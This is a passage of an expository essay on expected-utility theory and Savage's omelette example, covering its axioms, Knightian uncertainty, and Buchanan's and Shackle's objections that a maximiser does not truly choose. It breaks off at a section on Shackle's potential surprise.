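# Expected-utility maximisation under radical uncertainty: can it model real choice, and what follows for modelling artificial agents

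## What an expected-utility maximiser is

Expected-utility theory is the standard formal account of choice under uncertainty. An expected-utility maximiser lists the ways the world might turn out, gives each a probability, gives each possible result a number called its utility, and takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Economists and statisticians have based much of their work on this theory, and researchers in artificial intelligence adopted it as a model of a rational machine. Critics have objected to it for about a century. Some argue that people do not behave this way, and others argue that such an agent would not really be choosing at all.

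Early mathematicians of probability ranked gambles by the money they would bring in on average. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli objected with the case of a pauper who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, yet Bernoulli doubted that the pauper would be foolish to sell it for 9,000. He proposed averaging what the money is worth to its owner instead, since an extra ducat usually matters less to someone who already has many. The statistician Leonard Savage tells this history in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954), the book that gave the theory its most influential form. He also reports that later economists complained that Bernoulli gave no reason why a sensible person should care only about the average and not also about, say, the spread of the possible results. The philosopher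 Frank Ramsey, then the mathematician John von Neumann with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and then Savage himself answered this complaint by deriving the averaging from conditions on preferences that look reasonable.

### The omelette

In Savage's introductory example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette. A sixth egg may be rotten, and the cook must either use it now or waste it. The cook can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. The table gives Savage's six results, each with an invented utility in brackets.

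| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (6) | no omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (5.8) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (4.8) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, a good egg lost (4.9) | five-egg omelette (5) |

The columns are states. Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed, where "the world" is whatever the person is concerned about, here one egg. The cells are outcomes (Savage calls them "consequences"), which can be anything that may happen to the person. The rows are acts. Formally, an act is a function f that assigns an outcome f(s) to each state s, so breaking the egg into the bowl is the pair "six-egg omelette if good, no omelette if rotten". An event is a set of states. If a dozen eggs were in doubt,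 there would be 2¹² = 4,096 states, and the event "exactly one egg is rotten" would contain twelve of them.

With P(s) for the probability of a state and u for the utility of an outcome, the expected utility of an act is

EU(f) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)).

Suppose the cook gives the sixth egg a 0.9 chance of being good. Then:

- bowl: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.40
- saucer: 0.9 × 5.8 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 5.70
- throw away: 0.9 × 4.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.91

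The saucer has the highest expected utility. Washing it lowers utility by 0.2, but using it avoids a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole omelette. If p is the chance that the egg is good, the bowl's expected utility is 6p and the saucer's is 4.8 + p, so the bowl is better only when p is above 0.96. Throwing the egg away has an expected utility of 5 − 0.1p, which is best only when p is below about 0.18. These thresholds depend on the cook's tastes. If washing the saucer lowered utility by 0.5 instead of 0.2, the bowl and the saucer would tie at p = 0.9.

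Utilities represent preferences between gambles and need not measure pleasure. If the best result has a utility of 6 and the worst 0, a utility of 4.8 for the five-egg omelette with a dirty saucer means that the cook would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best result and a 0.2 chance of the worst. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so doubling every utility and adding ten would not change which act has the highest expected utility.

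Savage treated probability similarly. He distrusted asking people how likely they think something is, and preferred to look at how they would bet. In his example, a person holds a brown egg and a white egg. We offer him a dollar if the egg he picks is good, and promise to exchange both for good eggs whatever happens, so that only the dollar is at stake. If he picks the brown egg, Savage takes him to consider it more likely to be good than the white one.

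The table can seem too crude, and Savage enlarged it to deal with two such worries. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette, the table needs four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. If the cook wonders what would happen after a disaster, "break into bowl" is split into several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". A whole plan, with instructions for every contingency, counts as a single act that the agent picks at the start.

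### What the representation theorems prove

The central theorems of the subject start with preferences alone and derive both sets of numbers from them, so the cook doesn't need to have the numbers in her head.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with lotteries, meaning options whose results have known probabilities. Write L ≾ M when the agent finds M at least as good as L, L ≺ M when it strictly prefers M, and L ∼ M when it is indifferent. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. The conditions are then, in roughly the form used by Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*:

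- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≾ M or M ≾ L, or both. The agent can rank every pair.
- Transitivity: if L ≾ M and M ≾ N, then L ≾ N.
- Continuity: if L ≺ M ≺ N, there is some p strictly between 0 and 1 for which pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M. No result is so bad that a small enough chance of it could not be worth running.
- Independence: for any N and any p above 0, L ≾ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≾ pM + (1 − p)N. A component that two lotteries share makes no difference to their ranking.

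The theory also assumes that only the final probabilities count. A prize that depends on three heads in a row is as good as the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight balls. Independence was stated as an explicit axiom only late in the theory's development. Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, traces that statement to the economist Jacob Marschak in 1950.

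People defend each condition separately. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that leaves an agent with cyclic preferences worse off for certain. Many people doubt continuity when one of the outcomes is death, saying that no odds would persuade them to risk their life for £10. Stefánsson replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note, and so accept a tiny risk of death for £10.

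The theorem is that preferences over lotteries meet the conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that L ≾ M exactly when the expected utility of L is no higher than that of M. Any two such functions differ only in their zero point and unit.

Savage wanted the same result without assuming known probabilities. Preferences must again form a complete and transitive ranking, now of acts. He replaced independence with what he called the sure-thing principle. Suppose a businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to its value. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. More generally, the preference between two acts must depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. In symbols, take an event B and four acts f, g,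 f′ and g′. Outside B, f has the same outcomes as g, and f′ the same as g′. Inside B, f has the same outcomes as f′, and g the same as g′. Then if f ≾ g, also f′ ≾ g′.

Savage added five more postulates. One requires that the event a person would bet on to win a prize not depend on the size of the prize, and another that learning about the state of the world never reverse a preference between outcomes. From all seven he derived a single probability measure over events and a utility function, unique up to the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent prefers acts exactly in the order of their expected utilities. The result is striking because the postulates assume neither probabilities nor utilities. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, call this representation theorem the goal and culmination of Savage's enterprise.

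Both theorems are about an agent's preferences, not her thought processes. A cook who reaches for a saucer out of habit, and who has never heard of probability, can have preferences that meet every condition. The theorems then show only that an observer can represent her as maximising expected utility. Stefánsson emphasises the words "represented as" because the utilities describe the preferences numerically and need not correspond to anything the agent recognises. On this reading, the saucer has the higher utility because she prefers it, so it is a mistake to explain her choice by that utility.

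The axioms also apply to far more acts than anyone actually chooses between, because Savage counts every way of assigning outcomes to states as an act. His omelette example has two states and six outcomes, and so 36 acts, but the cook can choose only three of them. One of the others yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and no omelette if it is good. A few observed choices that fit the theory are therefore not nearly enough to show that an agent satisfies the axioms.

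### Risk, ambiguity and radical uncertainty

Savage's derivation of probabilities from preferences conflicts with an older view that some uncertainties have no probabilities to derive. The best-known source of this view is the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight began with cases where numbers are available. One can work out the chances of a die because its faces are alike. One cannot do that for fires, but one can count how many buildings burn. A champagne maker loses a steady proportion of his bottles to bursting and enters the loss as a cost. Knight contrasted these cases with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. The manufacturer does some calculations but ends up with an estimate, and his situation is too nearly unique for anyone to find enough similar cases to calculate a frequency. Knight used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and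 kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind.

Knight thought there were all gradations between the life-insurance table and the unique judgment, and he insisted that the manufacturer does form a view of how likely his own estimate is to be right. This allowed Savage's followers to reply later that if the manufacturer has a degree of confidence, it can serve as his probability, whether or not it is based on a frequency.

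John Maynard Keynes had a more systematic reason for resisting the reply. He took probability to be a logical relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it. In *The Measurement of Probabilities*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) set out to "limit, not extend" the popular doctrine that such relations are measurable. On Zappia's summary of his account, some probabilities have no numerical value, and for some pairs we cannot say that either is greater or that they are equal. In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his economics, Keynes (1937) counted the prospect of a European war and the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete as uncertain, but not roulette. He held that there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability in the two uncertain cases. Zappia cautions against reading this as a claim that nothing can be measured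 at all, because "calculable" may only mean "numerical", which would leave room for reasoning with rough comparisons.

Anyone who accepts Savage's postulates must give up this distinction. Pawitan and Lee (2021) write in *On rereading Savage* that such a person must treat all uncertainties like ordinary probability, so Donald Trump's re-election and the toss of a fair coin fall under one concept. The dispute is therefore partly about the axioms. Someone who thinks Knight's manufacturer may reasonably refuse to act on any single probability has to reject at least one of them, and in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued for doing so with bets on urns of unknown composition.

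Current usage distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: risk, ambiguity and radical uncertainty. The cook faces risk if the egg comes from a packer whose records show that one in ten is rotten. She faces ambiguity if she found the egg under a hedge and knows that it is either good or rotten, but has no basis for assigning a probability to either. She faces radical uncertainty if she cannot list all the possibilities. For example, the egg might turn out to be hard-boiled, a possibility she had left out of the table and given no probability at all. Stefánsson calls this condition unawareness, and he extends the term to missing outcomes and options. His example is solar geo-engineering, where there are plausibly both important contingencies that nobody has yet described and responses to climate change that nobody has yet thought of.

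Knight's word "uncertainty" covers the last two cases, which has caused much confusion. In *Ergodicity*, the economist John Kay uses "radical uncertainty" even more broadly, to include questions too vague to have a definite answer and processes that change while people are trying to predict them, as well as outcomes that nobody can identify in advance. The narrow sense is more useful for examining the theory. In that sense, an agent under radical uncertainty lacks the complete list of possible outcomes to which an agent facing ambiguity could assign probabilities.

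### Small and large worlds

Savage saw that his way of enlarging the table had no natural stopping point. If every doubt adds states and every later decision adds acts, a thorough agent has only one decision to make in its life, which is to choose now a complete policy for everything that might ever happen. Savage associated this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap". He called the extreme version "utterly ridiculous" because the task is beyond human ability, and he thought this was true even of planning a picnic or playing a game of chess.

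Savage's answer was to apply the theory only inside what he called small worlds, simplified problems such as one egg and one breakfast, in which one considers the possible outcomes before acting. He admitted that he could not give criteria for selecting these worlds and suspected that the selection was a matter of judgment and experience. This is awkward because a detail left out of the problem can determine which act is best, as the omelette example shows. The lecture slides *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* give a version in which the last egg is good with probability 0.8. Using the same bowl yields utility 5 if the egg is good and −1 if it is bad, while using a new bowl yields 4 or 3. Both acts have an expected utility of 3.8, so anything the description leaves out could break the tie. The slides list what else is in the fridge, which restaurants are open and whether the roommate is cranky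 among the possibilities.

Savage's own treatment of the problem, which is less well known than his omelette example, rests on the observation that outcomes in a small world are not really final. In his example, Jones is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The value of having the convertible depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm or someone in the family falls ill, although we usually treat having it as a definite result. In the full problem, which Savage called the grand world, the small-world outcome is itself an act with uncertain consequences.

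This can distort the probabilities. Suppose Jones thinks there is an even chance that his employer will move him south, and that a convertible would be worth 3 to him in the south and 1 in the north, with no car worth 0. He can choose either a convertible if he moves south or a convertible if he stays. The first offer is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him and the second only 0.5, so he takes the first. An observer who treats the convertible as one fixed prize will conclude that Jones expects to move. A convertible is worth 2 to Jones on average, so a 0.75 chance of winning one on a fair wheel would also be worth 1.5 to him. The observer would therefore infer that Jones puts the probability of moving at 0.75, although he believes it is 0.5. Savage proved more generally that a small world can satisfy all his postulates and produce a coherent probability measure that differs from the one the agent holds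 in the grand world. The two are sure to agree only if the average difference in value between the prizes is the same whether or not the event occurs, as when the prizes are cash and the events are the numbers drawn in an ordinary lottery.

Savage felt that the danger of being misled by such a world was remote. But he could find no practical way to test for one without relying on the grand world, and he called this difficulty "to say the least, ground for caution". Satisfying the axioms shows that choices are consistent within a model, but not that the model is the right one.

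Later writers turned Savage's distinction into a contrast between small worlds, where one can lay out all the possibilities in advance, and large worlds, where one cannot. Savage made a small world by ignoring distinctions within a complete grand world, but a large world in the later sense has no complete description. Kay compares small worlds to puzzles, which have a full specification and a right answer, and large worlds to mysteries, which have neither. He thinks that nearly everything of interest in business and finance is a mystery, and that looking for better axioms is the wrong response. He would rather study how good and bad decision makers work. Savage had conceded much of Kay's premise but would not have accepted his conclusion.

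### Predicting, advising, and saying what choice is

Whether any of this is an objection to expected-utility theory depends on what the theory is used for. Savage distinguished two uses of his postulates. The first is as an empirical theory of how people decide, which he thought crude because many of its predictions "can easily be observed to be false". The second is as a standard of consistency, like logic. People's violations don't refute such a standard, just as their mistakes in reasoning don't refute logic. Savage mainly used his postulates in this second way, to check the consistency of his own decisions.

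A problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais shows how the theory can fail to describe people's choices and still be defended as a guide to rational choice. In Stefánsson's version, people first choose between two options in a draw from 34 numbered tickets. One option pays £2,400 whichever ticket comes up, and the other pays £2,500 unless it is ticket 1, which pays nothing. Many people take the certain £2,400. The draw is then extended to 100 tickets, with the same prizes on the first 34 and nothing on the other 66. Many people now choose the £2,500 option. Independence rules out this switch, because the added tickets pay the same under both options. Psychologists and economists responded with new descriptive theories, such as prospect theory, that allow for the pattern. Savage, who had made the same pair of choices himself, decided on reflection that he had made a mistake and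 changed his preferences. Stefánsson reports that most economists still regard the theory as unchallenged as a guide to rational choice, while a number of philosophers think the original choices were perfectly reasonable. The experimental result alone does not settle which view is right.

Prediction and advice also need different things from utility. For prediction, it is enough that people behave as if they maximised something, and economists have often fallen back on this position when critics complained that the theory misdescribes the mind. Stefánsson points out that recommending a risky option because it has the highest expected utility requires utilities that exist before the choice and independently of it. Some failures affect both uses. If a state is missing from the table, neither a forecaster nor an adviser can include it in the average.

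A third use, usually left unstated, treats the theory as an account of what choosing is. The agent already has its list of states, its probabilities and its ranking of outcomes, and choosing means finding the act with the highest expected utility. Savage's description of his idealised person comes close to this. The person decides once, and "there is nothing for him to wait for", because that decision provides for every contingency. The economists G. L. S. Shackle and James Buchanan objected that this leaves no room for choice in any serious sense. Better predictions would not answer their objection, because a person's behaviour might be easy to forecast from a utility function even if deciding consisted of something else. Even if the objection is sound, it gives the cook no reason to reject the theory's advice to use a saucer.

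## The argument that a maximiser does not choose

James Buchanan made this objection in a presidential address to the Southern Economic Association, published in 1964, about what economists ought to study. Lionel Robbins had defined economics in the 1930s as the study of how people use scarce means that have alternative uses, and Buchanan thought this definition turned the discipline into applied mathematics. In the central passage, quoted in Sugden's *What should economists do now?* (2019), he argued that if an agent's utility function is complete in advance, choice becomes "purely mechanical" and involves no weighing of alternatives. If he knows what he wants, he wrote, "a computer can make all of my choices for me"; if he does not, no computer can derive his utility function, because it does not exist. The Fraser Institute's *What Should Economists Do—and Not Do?* illustrates the first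 case with someone who is certain that a peach will satisfy her more than a pear. For her, taking the peach is no more of a decision than paying $5 instead of $6 for the same glass of beer.

Buchanan accepted that such problems are real. Alain Marciano, reviewing the address for the economics website Econlib, explains that Robinson Crusoe has a computational problem to solve when he is alone on his island. Buchanan wanted economists to study what happens when Crusoe and Friday start to trade. In his book *Cost and Choice* (1969), he also accepted that models of maximisers often predict well, because people pursue money consistently enough. But he denied that these models were about choice. In them, he wrote, "Individuals do not choose; they behave predictably" when their circumstances change.

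Buchanan returned to the point in 1982, in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*. He disputed economists' common claim that a market produces the allocation of goods that an all-knowing planner would have designed. He argued that this comparison assumes people have fully determined utility functions, which the planner could read. If they did, there would be "no genuine choice behavior" by anyone. In his view people do not know what they will choose until they begin to trade, so not even an all-knowing planner could know it. That last step is doubtful, because a friend may know what I will order for lunch even if I don't. Buchanan's conclusion follows only with his added premise that people have free will.

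The English economist G. L. S. Shackle, whom Buchanan was reading in the 1970s, had a more radical view. He wrote in *Decision, Order and Time in Human Affairs* (1961) that "when a person decides he innovates", meaning that even complete knowledge of the situation before a decision would not let anyone predict the situation after it. Augier (2001), in *Typicality and Novelty*, quotes his later description of a choice as a thought "that is a first cause". He argued that we choose among imagined experiences because it is too late to reject an experience once we are having it. Shackle (1986), in *Decision*, concluded that people must invent their options, each made up of an action and the rival outcomes that seem possible, and that they stop inventing more only when they reach a deadline.

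Shackle believed there were limits to what could follow from any given event. *The Kaleidic Economics of G.L.S. Shackle* points out that he thought choosing would be pointless in a world without order. A decision needs what he called bounded uncertainty, which lies between perfect foreknowledge and complete ignorance. He had his own measure, potential surprise, for how possible an imagined outcome seems.

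The two economists therefore object to different parts of the theory. In Savage's omelette example, Buchanan doubts that the cook has utilities for the six results before she decides, while Shackle doubts that she even has a complete list of acts and results.

### The argument in steps

Buchanan's version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent chooses an act only if the act stays open until the agent settles it.
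2. A maximiser has fixed utilities, beliefs and constraints before it acts.
3. These imply which act the maximiser will take.
4. So nothing remains for the maximiser to settle, and it does not choose.

The third premise follows from the definition of a maximiser, except in a tie. If the cook gives the egg a 0.96 chance of being good, the bowl and the saucer both have an expected utility of 5.76, so her utilities do not determine which she will use. Such ties are little help in finding choice in the theory, because it would be odd if people chose only when they did not care which option they got.

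The first premise is harder to assess because "open" is ambiguous. An act might be open in Shackle's sense, that nothing true beforehand fixed it. It might also be open because the agent has not yet decided, or because she would have done something else if she had wanted to. Even if a maximiser's utilities and beliefs imply what it will do, its act can be open in the last two senses.

Critics usually argue that a maximiser does not deliberate, has nothing to regret and never learns. A 2020 essay on Econlib about *Cost and Choice* makes all three charges. Real diners struggle over whether to order steak or salmon, may wish they had ordered something else, and remember a bad steak on their next visit to the restaurant. According to the essay, there is nothing to discover in the standard model and nobody can have regrets.

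The model in that essay, however, gives the agent all the relevant knowledge as well as a fixed utility function. Expected-utility theory does not require full knowledge, and an agent who is uncertain about the state of the world can be disappointed and can learn. If the cook breaks the sixth egg into the bowl and it is rotten, she gets 0, whereas throwing the egg away would have given her 5. Her regret, in the sense of the gap between those results, is 5. She has also learned something about the egg and can revise her probabilities by Bayesian updating, the theory's standard rule.

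The theory rules out something narrower. If the cook weighed her evidence correctly and took the best act, she cannot discover that she decided wrongly given what she knew. Nor can she discover that she wanted something else all along, or that her table was missing a state. Some economists, however, have built theories in which anticipated regret affects the decision. Buchanan drew a similar distinction between suffering from a decision and regretting it. Someone who buys on credit feels the loss when the bill arrives, even if he expected it and would make the same purchase again.

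The first objection applies however much the agent knows about the world. Uncertainty about the egg changes the numbers the cook averages, but if the averages determine her answer, Buchanan would still ask what is left for her to deliberate about.

### Acting on one's own reasons

Compatibilism is the view that an act can be free even if earlier facts determine it. Sugden, an economist who admires Buchanan, defends a version of it against him. Over five years, Sugden had faced hundreds of choices between coffee and Coke, and he was fairly sure he had taken coffee every time. Anyone could have predicted this, but he felt no compulsion, because he could have had the Coke and did not want it. He also wanted Coke to stay on the menu in case his tastes changed. For Sugden, autonomy is a person's sense of being the cause of her own actions, and she can have that sense even when her decisions are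 highly predictable.

A sense of control can be mistaken, so the coffee example is not conclusive, but the reply need not rest on a feeling. The cook uses the saucer because she wants an omelette and thinks the egg may be rotten. If she had been more than 96 per cent sure the egg was good, she would have used the bowl. What she does depends on what she wants and believes. The conclusion that nothing remains for her to settle treats her wants and beliefs as if they were something outside her that had already determined the decision. On the compatibilist view, her settling the matter consists in those wants and beliefs leading her to use the saucer.

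Buchanan's answer concerned responsibility. In a 1979 essay he asked who could claim credit for results that "could have been predicted from nature", meaning from a person's genes or upbringing. This makes the argument much broader because, as Sugden observes, Buchanan was now grouping rational-choice theory with every other science that explains human behaviour. A model in which people follow habits or copy their neighbours leaves them just as little to decide as one in which they maximise. If the objection is to prediction or determinism as such, replacing expected utility with a more realistic psychology would not answer it.

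Unpredictability is not enough for choice either, since a coin toss is unpredictable. Augier takes up a paradox from the economist Brian Loasby, who wrote that if knowledge is perfect and the logic of choice compelling, "then choice disappears". But if a decision does not follow from anything the agent knows or wants, it is hard to distinguish from a random event. Shackle insisted that inspiration need not make conduct arbitrary, because people imagine only outcomes that they think possible. Augier finds that Shackle never explained where the knowledge that limits their imagination comes from. The limit also excludes only what people think impossible, so it gives no reason why someone who can see two possible plans adopts one rather than the other.

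### An implied answer still has to be found

A second reply is that the agent still has something to do even though its goals and beliefs imply the act. A chess program, for example, can have all the rules of chess and a utility for every possible ending: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Together these imply a best move, or several equally good ones, in every position. In principle, one could find the best moves by giving each finished game its value and working backwards to the opening, giving each earlier position the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is.

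No computer can examine every possible game of chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that one move by White and one by Black can together be played in about 1,000 ways. A game of forty such pairs of moves could then go in about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, ways.

A chess program looks some way ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are and compares the moves that lead to them. After looking four moves ahead, it may rank capturing a knight first. After looking six moves ahead, it may find that the capture loses the queen, and rank a quiet pawn move higher. Its goal, the rules and the position on the board are the same, but its ranking has changed because it has worked out more of the moves' consequences.

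Buchanan could say that this is his point, since a computer is making the choice. But he claimed both that an agent with a complete utility function chooses mechanically and that it does not weigh alternatives. The chess program's search is mechanical, and it consists of weighing alternatives. An agent's goals imply an act whether or not anyone has worked out which one, but any agent with limited computing power needs time to work it out and can make mistakes. Such an agent must also decide when further search is no longer worth the effort.

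The example does not help Savage's idealised person, who sees at once everything that follows from her beliefs and preferences. She has nothing to search for, so the charge that she does not deliberate is correct.

The chess example does not answer Shackle either. The rules of chess define every legal move and every way the game can end, so the program never has to think of a move that is not on the list. Shackle made the same complaint about game theory, the mathematical study of strategic behaviour. He admired the theory as the work of an original genius, but thought it paradoxical that it left no room for such genius in the people it described.

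### A utility function made afterwards

The second premise is that the maximiser has its utilities before it acts. A defender of the theory can reject this on grounds that Buchanan supplied. In his 1982 note, he allowed that an observer can look back over a person's decisions and describe them as maximising an "as if" function, but he denied that the function existed independently and held that people generate it by choosing.

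Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, finds that economists have used utility functions both to summarise choices and to describe the psychology behind them. For Paul Samuelson, a utility function summarised a person's choices conveniently in mathematical form and did not cause any of them. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen took a more psychological view, in which the agent may already have a ranking of the options in mind before choosing. Only a utility function of this psychological kind could determine a choice before the agent makes it, and the representation theorems require only a summary of choices.

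This reply answers Buchanan's argument but raises two difficulties. Rizzo mentions the first in passing. An observer can construct the summary only if the choices are transitive, and if the agent had no preferences before choosing, it is unclear what made them transitive. The second difficulty is more serious. If the observer may describe outcomes in any way he likes, he can find a utility function to fit any behaviour.

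Suppose a collector who owns print A eagerly swaps it for B, then swaps B for C, and then swaps C for A. If the outcomes are prints, no utility function fits. The swaps require u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), which together give u(A) > u(A). But suppose we take the outcomes to be whole histories, meaning complete records of what she held and did. Give the history

A → B → C → A

a utility of 1, and every other history a utility of 0. Her three swaps now maximise utility. The contradiction has gone because A at the start and A at the end are no longer the same outcome turning up twice. They are two parts of one history.

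The construction works for every pattern of behaviour. For any rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation it might reach, we can assign a utility of 1 to each history in which the agent always follows the rule, and 0 to every other history. Following the rule then guarantees a utility of 1, the highest possible, so it maximises expected utility whatever the probabilities are. The rule might be to copy a neighbour, to alternate between left and right, or to do whatever the agent most dislikes. Even an agent that acts at random maximises expected utility if every history has the same utility.

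We therefore learn nothing about the agent from a fit of this sort. Someone who has watched the collector's first two swaps, and who knows only that she maximises some function over histories, cannot predict whether she will make the third. *The Myth of Benevolence*, a chapter on what people seek when they act alone, calls utility "operationally empty" when it means only what people maximise.

Buchanan had seen economists fall back on this defence. In *Cost and Choice* he adapted an example of Adam Smith's in which hunters need one day to kill a deer and two to kill a beaver. An economist who assumes that they care only about working time will predict that one beaver trades for two deer. If the price shows no sign of moving towards that level, the economist can say that the hunters must have other tastes, perhaps for one kind of hunting over the other, and that the market is in equilibrium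 after all. Buchanan argued that this move turns a predictive theory into a purely logical one. The claim that people minimise costs has no empirical content until someone specifies the costs.

The remedy is to describe the outcomes before looking at the behaviour. Suppose we have already said that the collector cares only about prints and money, and that she prefers more money to less. If each swap then costs her a penny and she ends up with her original print and three pence less, the cycle counts against the claim that she is a maximiser. Somebody may object that she already enjoyed swapping before she made the trades. That is a reasonable hypothesis, and one could test it by seeing whether she will also pay to exchange a print for an identical one.

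A defender who wants the utility function to predict or explain the collector's behaviour must therefore give up part of the reply. Sugden makes a related point about the common definition of a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. Anyone who predicts from such a disposition treats it as distinct from the choice, and Buchanan was right that economists do this all the time. The collector must have the disposition before she chooses, though it need not be a ranking that she consults.

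### Predicting one's own choice

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi gave a different account of what has to be open. They held that an agent cannot assign probabilities to the options it is currently deciding among. Levi's slogan for this was that deliberation crowds out prediction. On their account, the agent can still predict its own later choices, and other people can predict its current one.

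One argument for the thesis starts from Savage's method of finding people's probabilities by seeing how they would bet. Suppose someone offers the cook a bet that adds 1 to her utility if she uses the bowl, at a price of x. If she takes the bet and uses the bowl, she gets 5.40 + 1 − x, which is more than the saucer's 5.70 whenever x is below 0.70. So she should pay up to 0.70 for a bet on an act she had no intention of performing, because the bet itself gives her a reason to perform it. The same calculation gives a top price of 1 for a bet on the saucer and 0.21 for a bet on throwing the egg away. The three prices add up to 1.91, whereas probabilities would add up to 1. The prices depend on how much it would take to change her mind, not on what she expects to do.

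Levi's own argument was about what it means to have an option. Suppose the cook is certain that she will take the best act, and has worked out that this is using the saucer. She is then certain that she will not use the bowl, and can no longer regard using it as something she might do. The saucer is the only option she has left, so the advice to take the best option gives her nothing to choose between. Levi concluded that people who are deliberating must not take their own rationality for granted.

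This is Buchanan's worry from the agent's side, but it leads to a different conclusion. An onlooker who knows the cook's utilities may predict that she will use the saucer, but that prediction doesn't settle the question for her. Her own certainty about what she will do settles it, and she normally reaches that certainty by deliberating. Savage's form of expected-utility theory is compatible with this because it assigns probabilities to states but not to acts.

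The main objection to the thesis is that people do seem to predict what they are about to choose. Sugden, who has ordered coffee hundreds of times, could look at a menu, say that he would very probably have coffee again, and still consider the Coke. The trouble with the bets shows that they are a bad way of measuring such an expectation, but he may still have one. Alan Hájek is among the philosophers who have defended self-prediction against Levi and Spohn. Levi's argument is stronger, but it works only against certainty, because I might still take an option that I give a one per cent chance of taking. The arguments therefore support a weaker claim, that an agent cannot deliberate about an act while certain that it will not perform it.

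### Which version survives

Compatibilism refutes the claim that an agent does not choose if its own wants and beliefs determine what it does. It will not persuade someone who agrees with Shackle that a choice must be a first cause, but that person's objection is to determinism and applies equally to any agent whose actions have causes. The chess example refutes the charge that a maximiser does not deliberate for every agent that has to work out what to do, which includes all real agents, but not for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Treating the utility function as a summary refutes the claim that the function fixed the act in advance, but this reply is available only to those who give up using the function to explain or predict anything.

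None of these replies addresses the version of the argument that says expected-utility theory does not explain where a maximiser gets its list of acts, its list of states and its ranking of results. A maximiser picks the best act once it has these. Shackle believed that choosing includes thinking of the alternatives, and Buchanan believed that it includes finding out what one wants. If either is right, the theory describes only the last stage of a choice.

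## When the list of possibilities is incomplete

The cook gives a probability of 0.9 to a good egg and 0.1 to a rotten one. These must add up to 1 because she assumes the egg is either good or rotten. If the egg could also be hard-boiled, and this has not occurred to her, she has left no probability for that possibility.

A cook who thinks of a hard-boiled egg and rules it out gives it a probability of zero, while a cook who has never thought of it gives it no probability at all. Neither can learn about it by Bayesian updating, which multiplies the old probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence. Zero times anything is zero, and without an old probability there is nothing to multiply. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) gives the example of someone estimating the proportion of red balls in an urn that she believes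 contains only red and black ones. If she draws a yellow ball, she has to start again with a new list of colours and new starting probabilities. Standard Bayesian theory has no rule for getting the new probabilities from the old ones.

Leaving out a possibility can be expensive. According to *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020), Lehman Brothers assumed in 2005 that, at worst, house prices would fall by 5 per cent over three years and then recover. If that is the worst outcome on the list, a crash gets no weight in the expected-utility calculation, however carefully analysts choose the other probabilities. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the bankers never thought of a crash or thought of one and dismissed it.

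### A state for everything else

The simplest repair is to add a state called "something else", which makes the list complete by definition. Derbyshire recounts that the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed this in 1981, in reply to an imaginary critic who worried about the scenarios they hadn't thought of.

The new state needs a probability, and nobody has much to base it on. People also tend to make it too small. For example, people often put their chance of being delayed tomorrow lower than the sum of their separate estimates for oversleeping, getting stuck in traffic and running into a friend. If an analyst has set aside too little probability for the new state and a new scenario turns up, she must take probability away from scenarios she has already described.

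The utility of the new state is a harder problem. Suppose the cook moves 5 per cent of her probability to "something else", leaving 0.855 for a good egg and 0.095 for a rotten one. In that unknown case, let x be the utility of using the bowl and y the utility of using the saucer. Then:

- bowl: 0.855 × 6 + 0.095 × 0 + 0.05x = 5.13 + 0.05x
- saucer: 0.855 × 5.8 + 0.095 × 4.8 + 0.05y = 5.415 + 0.05y

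The bowl is better than the saucer if x exceeds y by more than 5.7, which is almost the whole difference in utility between a six-egg omelette and no omelette. The cook can't rule out a gap that large, because she set her scale using outcomes she had thought of and has no reason to believe that the others fall within it. If she assumes that the unknown would affect both acts equally, then x equals y, the extra state cancels out, and she is left with her original comparison.

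Karni and Vierø (2014) built a model in which an agent expects to discover consequences she cannot yet imagine, and assigns them a utility. They base the model on her choices, so this utility represents how much she likes or dislikes the unknown in general. It might help an observer predict whether she will avoid unfamiliar options, but it would not help an adviser judge whether she is right to avoid them.

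### Shackle's potential surprise

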